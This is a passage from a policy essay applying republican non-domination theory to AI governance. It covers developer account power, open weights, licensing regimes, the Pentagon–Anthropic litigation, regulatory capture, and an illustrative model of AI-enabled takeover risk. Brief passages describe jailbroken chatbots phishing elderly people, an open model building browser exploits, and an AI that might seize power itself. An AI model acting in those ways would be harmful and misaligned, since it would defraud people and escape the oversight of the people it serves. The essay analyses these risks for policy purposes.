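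The comparison is weak even by Hamilton's standard. He follows Pettit in counting only more or less intentional attempts to make somebody's choices worse, and he excuses a train passenger who unknowingly takes someone's favourite seat. An advertising system that reveals a proposal is much more like the passenger than the master.

Hamilton has better evidence in an experiment that Facebook helped to run, published in 2014. Researchers altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users without their knowledge and found that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote more negative ones. The effect was tiny, but the experiment showed that Facebook could change what people saw, and to some extent what they wrote, without asking them. Hamilton also cites reporting that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, rejected proposals to limit inflammatory posts because they might hurt the company's profits.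 As evidence of how many people are exposed, he cites reporting that YouTube's recommendations account for more than 70% of the time people spend on the site.

He acknowledges that recent research has eased some fears about algorithms making users more extreme, but answers that the companies still have the power to influence society, whether or not they use it. That answer works if a company simply hasn't tried to radicalise anyone, because it still might. It doesn't work if the research shows that changing people's feeds barely changes their opinions, because then the company has less power over those opinions in the first place. It is easy to confuse evidence that a power is unused with evidence that it is weak, but total domination is lower only if the power is weak.

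Hamilton doubts that users can protect themselves by leaving, because avoiding data collection would mean almost complete disconnection from the internet, and people who did leave would still live under politicians whom other users had elected. He recognises some checks, such as Apple's option to refuse tracking and the European Union's laws on digital markets and services. These reduce what the companies can do unobserved. The EU's Digital Services Act also gives users some control over recommendations by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling, though the companies still design the options.

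Automation can also reduce domination, as Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue about government in *Rule by Automation*. They start from the discretion that officials always keep. For example, a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has wide discretion over whom to search, and courts often defer to the officer. Pettit accepts discretion if, among other conditions, citizens can contest decisions and have equal control over the laws. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough, because people still depend on the officer's will, and they note that public trust in officials is hard to secure anyway.

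They propose automating some of these decisions. On their view, an automated system can't dominate anyone because it has no will of its own. It applies the same rule to everybody, and nobody gains by flattering it. The obvious objection is that whoever designs the system rules through it. They answer that rules fixed in advance still leave people freer than case-by-case decisions do, because people know what to expect. But they accept that this isn't enough to meet Pettit's standard. The people's representatives would also have to put the system in place, citizens would need to be able to contest its decisions, and it could give weight only to factors that everyone could accept as relevant. A bank's loan algorithm that customers can't challenge wouldn't meet that standard, since it would only carry out the bankers' wishes.

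The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and Hamilton himself calls the arguments complementary. Both hold that the people who control an algorithm have the power and should answer to the public. Both make conceptual arguments, with examples that show where to look for domination, but neither measures how much of it any system adds or removes.

Together, they point to a risk for any government that automates its decisions with a commercial model. Suppose a benefits office replaces its caseworkers with a model it rents from a frontier developer. Claimants no longer depend on a caseworker's mood, but if the developer can alter the model without telling anyone, some of the caseworkers' discretion has passed to a private company. To meet Sparks and Jayaram's conditions, the office would have to control changes to the model as well as hear appeals. Modern language models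 also don't apply a fixed rule as a speed camera does, so the office should test whether the model decides consistently.

### What open weights change

If Victor Miller had run an open-weight model on his own computer, no developer could have ended the campaign by closing an account. The main republican argument for open release is that it protects users by removing this power from the developer, so nobody has to supervise how the developer uses it. Users can also keep an old version that suits them, and a benefits office could be sure that nobody outside it had altered the model.

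Open models offer only a partial escape. The largest ones need expensive servers, so most people would have to rent them, quite possibly from one of the five companies that own most of the chips. But several hosts can offer the same weights, so a customer whom one host turns away can use the model through another. OpenAI, by contrast, can withdraw ChatGPT from a person everywhere at once. Users who want newer open models also depend on developers to keep releasing them, which no developer has to do.

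They also give up some quality. The best open-weight models come from China and lag behind the best closed ones, by about three months on average according to an October 2025 estimate from Epoch AI. A model that far behind may be good enough for a small business, in which case a closed developer has little hold over the business. The short lag is less reassuring when the capability is dangerous. If OpenAI restricts Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, the restriction may matter only until an open model catches up.

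Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test of what such a model can do for an attacker. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security patches that hadn't yet reached Firefox's more than 200 million users and worked out which flaws the patches corrected.

The test is good evidence of capacity, because the attacks worked and an ordinary criminal could afford them. It gives only an upper limit on the number of people exposed, because an attacker can reach only those who haven't installed the patch. If a patch takes ten days to reach everyone, each flaw exposes a user for at most about 0.03 years, whereas a developer's power over an account lasts as long as the customer keeps the account. The test wasn't designed to show whether a real attacker would escape punishment. Measuring how much the model adds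 to an attacker's power would also require comparing its price with what a skilled human would charge for the same work.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen, 2025) reports that emails written by chatbots deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. This shows that AI can help fraudsters cause harm, but not how much open weights add, since the researchers also got deceptive emails from closed commercial models, and fraudsters have always been able to write their own.

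The power that a republican objects to in closed developers also helps them prevent misuse. A company that can close Miller's account can also close a hacker's, and in the joint statement Anthropic and OpenAI promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't cut off users or enforce such safeguards. Open release takes power from a few well-known companies and gives some of it to many people who may be hard to find. Whether that reduces domination depends largely on how often the police and software makers can stop or punish those who misuse it.

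### The missing measurement

Epoch AI's figures, the Firefox test and the Facebook experiment are evidence of what an agent could do or how many people it could reach, but none of them measures how likely an agent who wanted to interfere would be to get away with it, which is the factor *u* in the formula for total domination. Two developers with the same market share could differ greatly in *u* if only one of them had to give reasons for closing an account and allow appeals.

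Researchers could estimate this for developers by sampling closed accounts and recording why each was closed, how much notice the user got, whether anyone independent heard an appeal, and how long the user needed to find a substitute. This sample would miss customers who kept their accounts by saying nothing critical, so researchers would also have to ask business users whether they had ever held back a complaint for fear of losing access. For open weights, the comparable figure would be the share of attempted attacks that defenders block or the police punish. Attackers who are never caught are hard to count, so any such figure would overstate how well these checks work.

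## Gathering evidence on domination by those who grant licences

An office that could restrain AI developers would need considerable power. It would probably have to inspect laboratories, see secret evidence and stop companies from releasing valuable products. Pettit warned in 1997 that a state strong enough to protect people can become a worse threat than the dangers it was meant to remove. How far this warning applies to licensing depends on how officials use such power and what restrains them. No democracy yet licenses frontier AI by statute, so the evidence must come from laws and disputes that partly resemble licensing.

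### Life-savers who decide who may swim

In the 2026 paper, Pettit describes life-savers whom a local council hires to watch a beach. He says they would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Even if they used that power only to keep weak swimmers out of rough water, everybody would still need their permission. They would have much less power if they had to admit anyone who could swim fifty metres and beachgoers could appeal to the council, even though they would still turn some people away.

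Pettit identifies three powers that would let a state dominate its citizens. *Corralling* power lets the state keep people within its borders. *Discriminatory* power lets it deal with an individual as it likes, without treating similar cases alike. *Discretionary* power lets it choose the rules at will, even if they then apply to everyone.

A licensing office wouldn't have corralling power unless the state also stopped companies or engineers from leaving. Moving abroad would help little, though, if a developer's chips and customers are in the United States. The office would have discriminatory power if it could hold a critic to a stricter standard than a friend. Pettit's remedy is general, stable laws that every agency interprets the same way and that independent judges enforce. Vague criteria or the lack of a deadline for decisions would weaken this protection.

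An office could also treat all applicants alike and still have too much discretion. If it could lower the permitted level of risk a week before a launch, every developer would depend on its goodwill. Pettit relies on popular control, including public scrutiny of appointments, to guard against this.

To judge whether the refusal of a licence passes Pettit's tough-luck test, a company would need written reasons and a record of similar decisions. A learner driver who fails a driving test can compare the result with thousands of others. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a licensing office might never decide two cases similar enough to compare, and the company would have to rely more on independent review.

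### Laws and proposals at the end of 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can ask a court to fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation.

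New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers can already register. Registration would amount to a licence if officials could reject or cancel it whenever they thought a model too risky, but the Act's central duties are disclosure and reporting. Illinois's SB 315 goes a little further by requiring annual audits. A bad audit could embarrass a company and help officials prove a violation, but the auditor can't take a model off the market. None of the three laws is a licensing law. They give officials little power over developers and leave most of the developers' own power in place.

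The European Union's AI Act also lets developers release general-purpose models without permission, although they must notify the European Commission about the most powerful ones. The Commission can later require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that depends on European sales has similar reasons to worry about this power, although it isn't a licence either. The company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which puts some check on the power.

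The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to licensing. It would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. As introduced, the bill does not require systems to pass the tests, but officials could delay a launch by asking for more information. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* and ControlAI's plan for Britain go further and propose real licences.

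Bills and proposals are evidence of what an office would be allowed to do, but only weak evidence of how its staff would use their discretion. American officials exercised some discretion of this kind in June 2026, when they applied export controls to two Anthropic models without a published framework. A developer in that position can't tell whether officials have singled it out or would have treated any other company the same way.

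### China's approval process

China has the closest thing to a working licensing system. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an official filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China before they launch such a service. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

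A technical standard published in 2024 required applicants to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it was supposed to answer.

Numerical thresholds make it harder to treat applicants differently. But officials still have a lot of discretion over what is acceptable, since the standard lists damage to the national image among the risks. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou that had failed at its first attempt for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked its peers for advice, guessed at what to change, and passed on its second attempt after a process that took months. This is only one company's experience, but an applicant that has to guess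 why it failed has little reason to put the failure down to bad luck. Suing the agency is also unpromising in China, where the courts are under the leadership of the Communist Party.

The approval process affects the public as well as the applicants, because officials can decide what a chatbot may tell its users about their government. China censored newspapers and websites long before it had chatbots, which suggests that a government can use a licence for whatever purposes it already has, rather than that AI licensing itself leads to censorship. A country with free elections and independent courts would have stronger checks on those purposes.

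The process is also weak evidence about a licence to train frontier models, because it covers services offered to the public and not research inside a company. It does show that an office can decide hundreds of applications without crippling an industry, since Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. But the number of approvals doesn't show how many services the agency refused or how many companies never applied.

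### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The best evidence of how American courts would treat an official who turned against an AI company comes from a contract dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon asked Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to let it use the Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop both bans. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

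A credible threat of this kind is already interference, because it attaches a penalty to refusing. Anthropic refused anyway. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. It rested on two statutes, which is why two courts reviewed it, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. (CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

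In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process before acting, and broken the first statute. Officials had relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery, but they later conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a threat. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but found that it may not use a sweeping ban to punish a critic.

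Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government under the other statute. The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for its conclusion that Claude posed a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and the parties had disputed whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

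This second statute restrains the Secretary quite tightly as written, but its limits turned out to be weaker in practice. He must state in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned report that quotes the opinion, the majority considered any error in giving late notice harmless because Anthropic had since presented its case and lost. The majority also accepted "a clean break" instead of an inquiry into each use of Claude.

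The court also defined risk broadly. CCIA points out that the definition covers a supplier that restricts its product openly and without hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. The same safeguards in a licensing law could restrain the licensing office just as loosely.

The two courts also disagreed about something close to Pettit's tough-luck test. In retaliation cases, American courts ask whether the government would have done the same thing if the victim had kept quiet. Lin held that the government had not shown this, while the majority in Washington found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. Each view has some merit. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services should allow "any lawful use", so Anthropic was not the only company expected to accept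 that term. This explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a company that made boots for the army couldn't use Claude for its accounts.

The rulings conflict less directly than their results suggest. The wider ban on business with Anthropic was an issue in the California case, and Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the statute she applied. But Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that an under secretary announced a week after Lin's ruling that the company was still a designated risk. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government also told the appeals court that the two determinations were distinct actions. An official who can choose between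 two statutes may therefore be able to keep acting under one after losing in court under the other.

Courts can also be too slow to protect people. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic had presented evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Anthropic could afford to keep litigating, but a new company with one product might well give in.

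The outcome may still change. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That phrase is almost the republican definition of domination. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

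People outside Anthropic are affected too. As Saenz explains, Pettit argues in *Republicanism* that people are free only if others in the same "vulnerability class" are also protected. For example, a woman whom everyone treats well is still at risk in a society that doesn't protect women. Other AI companies with government contracts are in the same class as Anthropic, and Henderson warned that whoever replaced it would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Some employees of OpenAI and Google evidently saw this danger, since they filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor.

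The government's case also has a republican side. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that people accountable to the public should define the terms of war, and that no company should have a "private veto" over lawful operations. A supplier that could switch off an army's software at will would have alarming power. Lin found, however, that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits on the Pentagon, although the appeals court was right that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do by training it. But an official who restrains a company's power also needs a check on his own, and answering to the President isn't enough if the President shares his grudge.

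A customer that stops buying is different from an office that can stop a company selling to anyone. Judges usually defer more to the military than to civilian regulators, so a licensing office might face stricter review than the Pentagon did. But it would probably cite national security often, and losing a licence would harm a company more than losing one customer. The case is strong evidence that American officials are willing to single out an AI company, and that the courts may restrain them only in part. Still, one dispute with one company is far too little evidence to estimate how often an official with a grudge against a developer would get away with acting on it.

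### Offices that favour the companies they license

An office can also become too friendly to the industry it regulates and serve it instead of the public, which is called *regulatory capture*. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that this is the normal result, because industries seek out regulation and get it designed mainly for their own benefit.

Capture of the licensing office could affect total domination in two ways. If the office approved whatever large developers proposed, their power over users would remain about as unchecked as before. If it refused newcomers to protect established companies, those companies would gain new power over their rivals.

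North Carolina's dental board is a clear example of a licensing body that kept out competitors. Most of its members were practising dentists, and it drove people who weren't dentists out of the teeth-whitening business by sending dozens of letters telling them to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board had no immunity from antitrust law, because the state did not actively supervise it. The case is a good argument against letting developers choose the members of a licensing office, but it is weaker evidence about an office staffed by civil servants.

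A study of American banks is more informative about ordinary officials. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same banks under the same rules. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the law fixed the rotation in advance, differences between the banks can't explain the gap. The researchers attributed it partly to the weight state examiners gave to the local economy, and found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Honest officials might similarly go easy on AI developers if they thought the national economy depended on those developers.

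AI developers also know far more about their models than officials do. American aviation regulators had the same problem with aircraft and let Boeing employees approve some of the company's own work. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure. A congressional committee later cited the survey in its investigation of the 737 MAX crashes. A licensing office that relied on developers to test their own models would risk similar pressure on the employees who did the testing.

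The direct evidence about AI is thinner. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, and 15 described companies influencing which issues regulators consider. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The interviews record informed opinion about how capture might work, but they don't measure how often it happens. We also can't use banking and aviation to estimate the rate of capture for an office with only a few, extremely rich applicants, where the risk may well be higher.

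### One state project

If the state built frontier AI itself, no company would have to apply for a licence. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider this arrangement in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) They compare how one project and several would affect competition with China, the theft of AI secrets, and the concentration of power. A single project could bring more government resources to security, but it would also be a more attractive target. It might end the race between Western companies but provoke China to race harder.

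Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a single project would be better overall, but tentatively guess that it would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power. With several projects, a rival may be able to resist or expose one whose leaders abuse their position, and access to the technology is likely to be wider. A single project would remove these checks, so preventing abuse would depend on how well the government controls its own programme. The argument is plausible but speculative, because no such project exists.

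The history of the American nuclear programme provides some evidence about a comparable monopoly. After the Second World War, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission control of nearly all nuclear technology. In 1954 the commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. His lawyers could not see all the evidence against him. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules, but Oppenheimer had died in 1967.

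An engineer who falls out with OpenAI can go to work for Google, but one who lost a clearance under a single project couldn't do frontier work anywhere in the country. This would give officials a good deal of discriminatory power over the people best able to notice abuses. But one famous Cold War case doesn't show how often officials would use that power, and an AI project might need less secrecy than a bomb project.

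The commission also licensed private nuclear reactors while promoting nuclear power. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, after critics complained that the commission put promotion first. A state AI project that judged the safety of its own models would have the same conflict of interest.

A state project might have one advantage for ordinary users, because the American constitution's guarantees of free speech and due process restrain the government but generally not private companies. A user whom officials cut off for criticising the President could sue them on grounds that an OpenAI customer doesn't have against OpenAI. But the OpenAI customer can switch to Anthropic or Google the same day, while the user of the state's system might have to wait months for a ruling.

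## Comparing arrangements of AI control in numbers

A licensing office would probably take some unchecked power away from AI developers and gain some of its own. The total amount of domination could rise or fall depending on the size of these two changes, and nobody has measured either. An example with invented scores and probabilities can still show how to make the comparison and which inputs matter most.

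### Everyday power and the chance of a takeover

Each person gets a yearly score from 0 (nobody dominates them) to 1 (they are wholly in another's power). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that slavery may be the clearest case of domination, so a slave would score close to 1. The score combines the importance of a person's liberties, how badly other agents could damage them, and how unchecked those agents are. The example covers twenty years and counts only domination connected with AI.

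Two numbers describe each arrangement. The everyday score, b, is the average person's score while politics continues roughly as it does now, and p is the chance that a small group uses AI to take over the government. As a simplification, a takeover can happen only at the end of year 5, and it raises everyone's score to 0.9 for the remaining 15 years.

Without a takeover, the average person's total is 20b. A takeover adds 0.9 − b in each of the last 15 years, so:

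Expected total = 20b + 15p(0.9 − b)

Suppose that with a few unlicensed developers, b is 0.10 and p is 0.06. Everyday domination contributes 20 × 0.10 = 2.00, and the possible takeover contributes 15 × 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.72. The total is equivalent to 2.72 years of complete domination for each person.

| Arrangement | b | p | Everyday part | Takeover part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few unlicensed developers | 0.10 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.72 | 2.72 |
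| Accountable licensing | 0.12 | 0.03 | 2.40 | 0.35 | 2.75 |
| One state project | 0.15 | 0.08 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 3.90 |
| Open release of model weights | 0.13 | 0.04 | 2.60 | 0.46 | 3.06 |

Licensing has an everyday score of 0.12. The office reduces the developers' power over other people, which lowers private domination from 0.10 to 0.08, but its own power adds 0.04 of public domination, twice the reduction. In return, its inspections halve the chance of a takeover. The state project has the highest chance of a takeover because it puts the strongest systems under a single command. Open release makes everyday misuse easier, but a group planning a takeover can't count on having better AI than everyone else. Someone who expected these arrangements to work differently would choose different inputs.

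Licensing has a lower everyday score and a lower chance of takeover than either the state project or open release, so it ranks better than both whatever the weight on takeovers. The state project would rank worse than unlicensed developers even with no risk of takeover, because its everyday score alone, 3.00, is higher than their total. Only unlicensed developers and licensing are close, with totals that differ by 0.03.

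### Where licensing breaks even

With an everyday score of 0.12, licensing has a total of 2.4 + 11.7p, where p is the chance of a takeover. This equals the total for unlicensed developers, 2.72, when p is about 0.027, so licensing does better only if it brings the chance of a takeover below about 2.7%. The example assumes 3%, so a slightly more effective office would reverse the result.

Regulators use this kind of break-even analysis when they can't put a figure on the benefits of a rule. They can ask whether there is good reason to think that licensing would bring the chance of a takeover below 2.7%, without estimating that chance exactly. That is still a hard question, but people who disagree about the exact figure may agree on whether it would be below 2.7%.

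The chance without licensing is just as uncertain. Suppose two legislators agree that licensing would halve that chance, whatever it is. Licensing then has the lower total only if the chance without it is above about 6.5%. If one legislator thinks it is 12% and the other thinks it is 3%, the first should vote for licensing and the second against it.

| Change to the example | Unlicensed developers | Licensing |
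|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| Both chances of takeover doubled | 3.44 | 3.10 |
| Both chances of takeover halved | 2.36 | 2.58 |
| Period of 50 years instead of 20 | 7.16 | 7.05 |
| Possible takeovers left out | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Licensing with an everyday score of 0.09 | 2.72 | 2.16 |
| The same, with possible takeovers left out | 2.00 | 1.80 |

The twenty-year period is arbitrary, and Lovett's formula, as BIEN quotes it, includes a society's future members. Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration* that a regime built on AI could be unusually hard to remove. If machines did the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings would have little effect, and the AI could keep serving a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. If a takeover lasts until the end of whatever period one chooses, licensing comes out better for periods longer than about 27 years. But a longer period also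 requires guesses about everyday domination in the 2060s and 2070s, and nobody has a basis for making them.

Leaving out takeovers has a much larger effect. If someone counts only the power that people already have, unlicensed developers win by 2.0 to 2.4, and no reduction in the risk of a takeover could help licensing. Pettit wouldn't ignore that risk, since he thinks possible domination matters in proportion to its probability. To keep actual and possible domination apart, someone can report the everyday and takeover parts separately, as in the first table.

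A better licensing law would avoid this dispute. Suppose the law also gives users a right of appeal when a developer closes their accounts, which lowers private domination to 0.06, and courts review the office's decisions quickly, which lowers public domination to 0.03. The everyday score is then 0.09 and the total is 2.16. Licensing now has the lower total whether or not takeovers are included. Without takeovers, the totals are 1.8 for licensing and 2.0 for the alternative. With takeovers included, licensing would have the lower total even if it somehow raised the chance of a takeover to 7.5%.

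These appeals and reviews affect everybody in all twenty years, even if they seem minor next to preventing a coup. In the original example, lowering the everyday score by 0.01 reduces licensing's total by about 0.20, while lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point reduces it by about 0.12. Legislators also know much more about writing a right of appeal than about preventing a kind of coup that has never happened.

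### Power the government already has

So far, the score for unlicensed developers has assumed no public domination. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggest that this assumption may be too generous. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order covered every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", and that Anthropic shut the models off for all customers to make sure it complied. On 1 July, Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls without ever explaining them.

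Such episodes may become more common. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, in May and June 2026. The median forecast in each group was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already public.

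Suppose this unpublished power adds 0.02 to everyone's score, raising the total for unlicensed developers from 2.72 to 3.10. If a licensing law replaced the power with published criteria and appeals, the total under licensing would stay at 2.75, and licensing would score clearly better. But if the law added a licensing office and left the power in place, the total under licensing would rise to 3.14, and leaving developers unlicensed would still score slightly better. The comparison therefore depends partly on which existing powers the law repeals.

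### When the burden falls on one group

A low average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. The better licensing law has an everyday score of 0.09, made up of 0.06 for private domination and 0.03 for public domination. Suppose that the office can order developers to cut off foreign residents at will, with no reasons and no appeal, but has no such power over citizens. Everyone still bears the 0.06 of private domination, but all the public domination falls on foreign residents. If they make up 5% of the population, an average of 0.03 means that each of them bears 0.60 of public domination, which brings their everyday score to 0.66.

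The average total is still 2.16, but each citizen can expect 1.58 and each foreign resident 13.31. With unlicensed developers, each person can expect 2.72, assuming that the developers' power affects everybody equally.

Pettit asks for adequate security that people enjoy equally. If a score of 0.20 or less counts as adequate, everyone has adequate security under unlicensed developers unless there is a takeover. Under licensing, one person in twenty falls far short of it. A state that puts this requirement first would choose unlicensed developers, although licensing has the lower total score.

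The possibility of a takeover complicates this comparison, because a takeover would leave everybody without adequate protection and is twice as likely without licensing. One could therefore compare the arrangements by the average amount by which people's scores are expected to exceed 0.20. With unlicensed developers, only a takeover would raise anybody's score above 0.20, and the expected excess per person is 0.06 × 15 × 0.70 = 0.63. Under licensing, the everyday burden on foreign residents contributes 0.46 to the average, and the chance of a takeover brings it to 0.76, so the arrangement with unlicensed developers still does better.

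The result reverses if the law gives foreign residents the same appeals as citizens. Even if this spread the public domination evenly instead of removing it, everyone would have an everyday score of 0.09, and the expected excess under licensing would fall to 0.32, about half the figure for unlicensed developers. The equality requirement therefore counts against this particular power over foreign residents, and the legislature can meet it without giving up licensing.

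Private domination can also be unequal. An average of 0.10 under unlicensed developers might consist of 0.05 for most people and 0.55 for the tenth of the population whose livelihoods depend on one company's model. An equality requirement would then count against leaving developers unlicensed. The total also depends on who is counted. A government that counted only its own citizens would give the unfair licensing law a total of 1.58 and rate it as excellent.

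### Errors that can reverse the result

Not every harm is domination. In *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, Cotton describes a factory that dumps its waste on a neighbouring farm. The farmer can do nothing to influence the factory. On Lovett's definition, the factory and the farmer have no social relationship, so the factory doesn't dominate the farmer. Cotton regards this as a serious gap in a theory of justice. Pettit's definition would cover a factory owner who could knowingly ruin the farm and go unpunished, but not one whose tank leaked by accident.

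This matters because forecasts of AI harm are easier to find than forecasts of AI domination. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Using 0.62 as p would give a total of 9.44 for unlicensed developers, most of it from disasters that put nobody in anyone's power. Preventing such disasters may be the best reason to license AI, but they should be counted in a separate column from domination.

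An AI system that seized power for itself is harder to classify. In the 2026 paper, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. An AI able to take over a country would seem to qualify, so p should arguably include the possibility of an AI seizing power. If p does include it, it should be included under all four arrangements.

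An analyst can also easily count one power twice. Someone might raise the everyday score of unlicensed developers from 0.10 to 0.12 because a developer may one day seize the government, and then include the same seizure in p. This would bring the total to 3.10 and wrongly make licensing come out ahead. A power that a developer and the office can use only together should also count once. But if either can close an account without the other, the user has to please both, and both powers should count.

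Supporters of licensing may forget that the people who check developers also need checking. If the public part of licensing's everyday score is left out, its total falls from 2.75 to 1.97, and licensing goes from narrowly losing the comparison to easily winning it. The same mistake can affect p. Hadshar warns that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. The 3% chance under licensing might consist of 2% for developers and 1% for officials. If the office's access to AI raised the officials' share to 2%, licensing's total would rise to 2.87.

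Whoever checks the officials needs checking too, but the series of scores can end with ordinary voters if Pettit is right that the public can act together only where it has a ready plan, such as an election. A court or an oversight committee can decide on new plans, so its power over developers and their staff still needs a score.

The final error is to read too much into small differences between totals. The totals of 2.72 and 2.75 differ by about 1%. If the everyday scores could be wrong by 0.02 in either direction, each total could be wrong by nearly 0.4, more than ten times the difference between them. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), no scientific method can determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. The same is true of the odds that somebody will use AI to take over a democracy. On the original inputs, unlicensed developers and licensing are therefore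 too close to separate. Cotton argues that there will always be several ways to minimise domination, and that republicans need other values to choose among them. They also need other considerations to decide a near tie, and here the cost of licensing or its effect on accidents could reasonably do so.

### The inputs with the least evidence

Researchers could start to measure everyday scores from records of closed accounts, refused permits and appeals. The chance of a takeover is much harder to study. Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never have coups and that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. That history suggests a low figure, but it may be a poor guide if plotters with AI no longer need many helpers.

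The closest thing to an estimate is another result from the Forecasting Research Institute. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that by 2040 two more of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian. Eight of the ten are democracies today. If all eight faced the same, independent risk, it would be about 12% for each, twice the figure in the example for unlicensed developers. But the risks are surely connected, and a country can become authoritarian without anyone using AI to seize power or acquiring as much control as a score of 0.9 implies. The forecast also depends heavily on the assumption of rapid progress. When the survey made no assumption about the pace of AI, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states to stay about the same.

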